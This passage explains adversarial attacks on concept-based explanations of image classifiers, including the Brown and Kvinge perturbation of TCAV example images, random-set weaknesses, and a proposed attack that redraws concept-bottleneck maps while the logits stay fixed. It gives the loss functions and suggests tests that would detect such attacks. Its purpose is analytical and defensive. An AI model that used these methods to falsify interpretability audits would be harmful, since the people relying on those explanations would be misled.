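Some explanation methods define a concept through a small set of example images. The best known is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To ask whether stripes matter to a network's prediction of "zebra", a researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images, and records the activations $a(x)$ that they cause in one layer. A linear classifier then separates the two groups. The vector $v$ that points across its boundary towards the striped images is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the zebra score $s$ to stripes in photograph $x$ is

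$$S(x)=\nabla s\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

and the researcher averages it over many zebra photographs.

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example images. They altered each striped image $x_i$ so that its activations moved towards the average $\mu$ of the activations of unrelated images:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|a(x_i+\delta)-\mu\big\|$$

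The network, its predictions and the zebra photographs all stay the same. Only the reported importance of stripes changes.

The simplest concept vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. For example, with two units, the striped images might average $(3,1)$ and the random images $(1,1)$, which gives $v=(2,0)$. Suppose the zebra score increases only with the first unit. After the attack, the striped images might average $(1.2,\,1.6)$, so $v=(0.2,\,0.6)$. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the sensitivity drops from 1 to about 0.32. The attack has removed most of the difference between the groups, and the remaining difference points in a direction largely unrelated to stripes.

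Brown and Kvinge tested the attack on InceptionV1, an ImageNet network, using 40 striped images and a perturbation bound of 8/255. They repeated each measurement with 70 sets of 50 random images. Across four layers, the attack lowered the importance score of stripes for zebras from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. Images altered to attack this network also lowered the score in two networks with other designs, except at one layer of the second.

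A targeted version of the attack replaced $\mu$ with the average for another concept. It altered photographs of corgis so that their activations in the network resembled those of honeycomb textures, and corgis then appeared important for recognising honeycombs. Attacks on bubbles and dumbbells had the same effect.

The same altered images also changed a second kind of picture. Faceted feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates one unit and steers it towards a concept such as stripes, using the same kind of vector. In the version published in 2023, Brown and Kvinge measured how far apart sets of these generated images were on a scale of perceptual distance:

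| Sets of generated images | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two sets of unaltered examples | 0.26 |
| Unaltered examples and no concept at all | 0.96–1.08 |
| Unaltered examples and examples with random noise | 1.14–1.21 |
| Unaltered examples and attacked examples | 1.34–1.39 |
| Examples with random noise and attacked examples | 0.36 |

The paper compares the attack with the 0.26 between unaltered sets, but random noise is a better comparison. Noise moved the generated images almost as far as the attack did, so most of the effect may come from the method's fragility rather than the attacker's choice of perturbation. The TCAV scores are better evidence for the attack because noise left them at 0.61 to 0.67, although it still accounted for about half of the drop in one layer.

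Visualising the concept vector doesn't reliably reveal the attack. Brown and Kvinge generated images from clean and attacked vectors, and those from attacked vectors still resembled the original concept, apart from odd colours.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point to the random images as a further weakness. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true average activations of non-concept and concept images, the difference vector from $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples has

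$$\mathbb E[v]=\mu_2-\mu_1,\qquad \text{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe the spread of the two groups. More examples reduce the random variation but not the dependence on $\mu_1$. In the calculation above, non-concept images that averaged $(3,-1)$ instead of $(1,1)$ would turn $v$ from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, and stripes would seem irrelevant to zebras although nobody had altered an image. Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrate an attack on TCAV, but it manipulates the vector directly. It is a worst case and doesn't show how far an attacker could get by choosing examples.

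### Models built from concept vectors

A CBM built from a trained network, such as PCBM, can obtain its concepts in the same way. Engineers compute a vector for each concept from example images, and the model scores a photograph by the position of its activations along that vector. Such a model probably shares the weakness that Brown and Kvinge exploit, although they did not test one.

Altered examples would do more harm in a CBM than in TCAV, because the vector produces the scores that $f$ receives, so they would affect every later photograph. If an attacker made the examples of "striped wing" resemble those of "spotted wing", the model would give spotted birds high scores for "striped wing". The engineers might not notice the error from the model's accuracy, because they train $f$ on these scores and it can learn to associate "striped wing" with spotted species. They could find the error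 by checking the scores against photographs with known concepts.

An ordinary CBM is less exposed because it learns each concept from the whole training set, so an attacker would have to alter thousands of photographs instead of 40. Versions of PCBM that derive their vectors from text have no example images to alter, but they depend on the model that links text to images.

### Redrawing a concept map while the scores stay fixed

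As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which an attacker redraws a CBM's concept map while the concept scores stay the same. Sridhar, for example, attacks the scores and not the map. The experiment would need only a small change to the method of Dombrowski and colleagues. If $M_j$ is the map for concept $j$ and $\ell(x)$ the list of all concept logits, the attacker would minimise

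$$\|M_j(x+\delta)-M^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\|^2$$

Holding the logits fixed is stricter than holding the scores fixed.

The attack would probably work on maps computed with gradients. A typical input image has about 150,000 pixel values, and keeping 112 logits constant rules out at most 112 independent directions of small change. Dombrowski and colleagues already kept the probabilities of 1,000 classes nearly constant. The concept part of a CBM is an ordinary image network, so it should have the same sharp bends.

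When a model computes a score from a map, an attacker has less freedom to change the map without changing the score. SALF-CBM averages 49 cells to get the score, so an attacker who lowers the cell over the crown by 8 has to raise other cells by a total of 8 to keep the score the same. The attacker could still move the evidence from the crown to the sky. SL-CBM doesn't have this constraint, because its scores depend only partly on its maps.

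If a network scores "brown crown" from the branch, such an attack could make it appear to use the crown. An attacker could also combine it with concept erasure by adding a third term to the loss that keeps the map close to the clean one. An experimenter could test for either attack by restoring regions of the original photograph and recording the logits. In the wing example, the map moved completely, but restoring either region changes the logit by at most 0.004. An attacker who expected this test might try to manipulate its results, so the experiment should include attacks on both the map and the region test.
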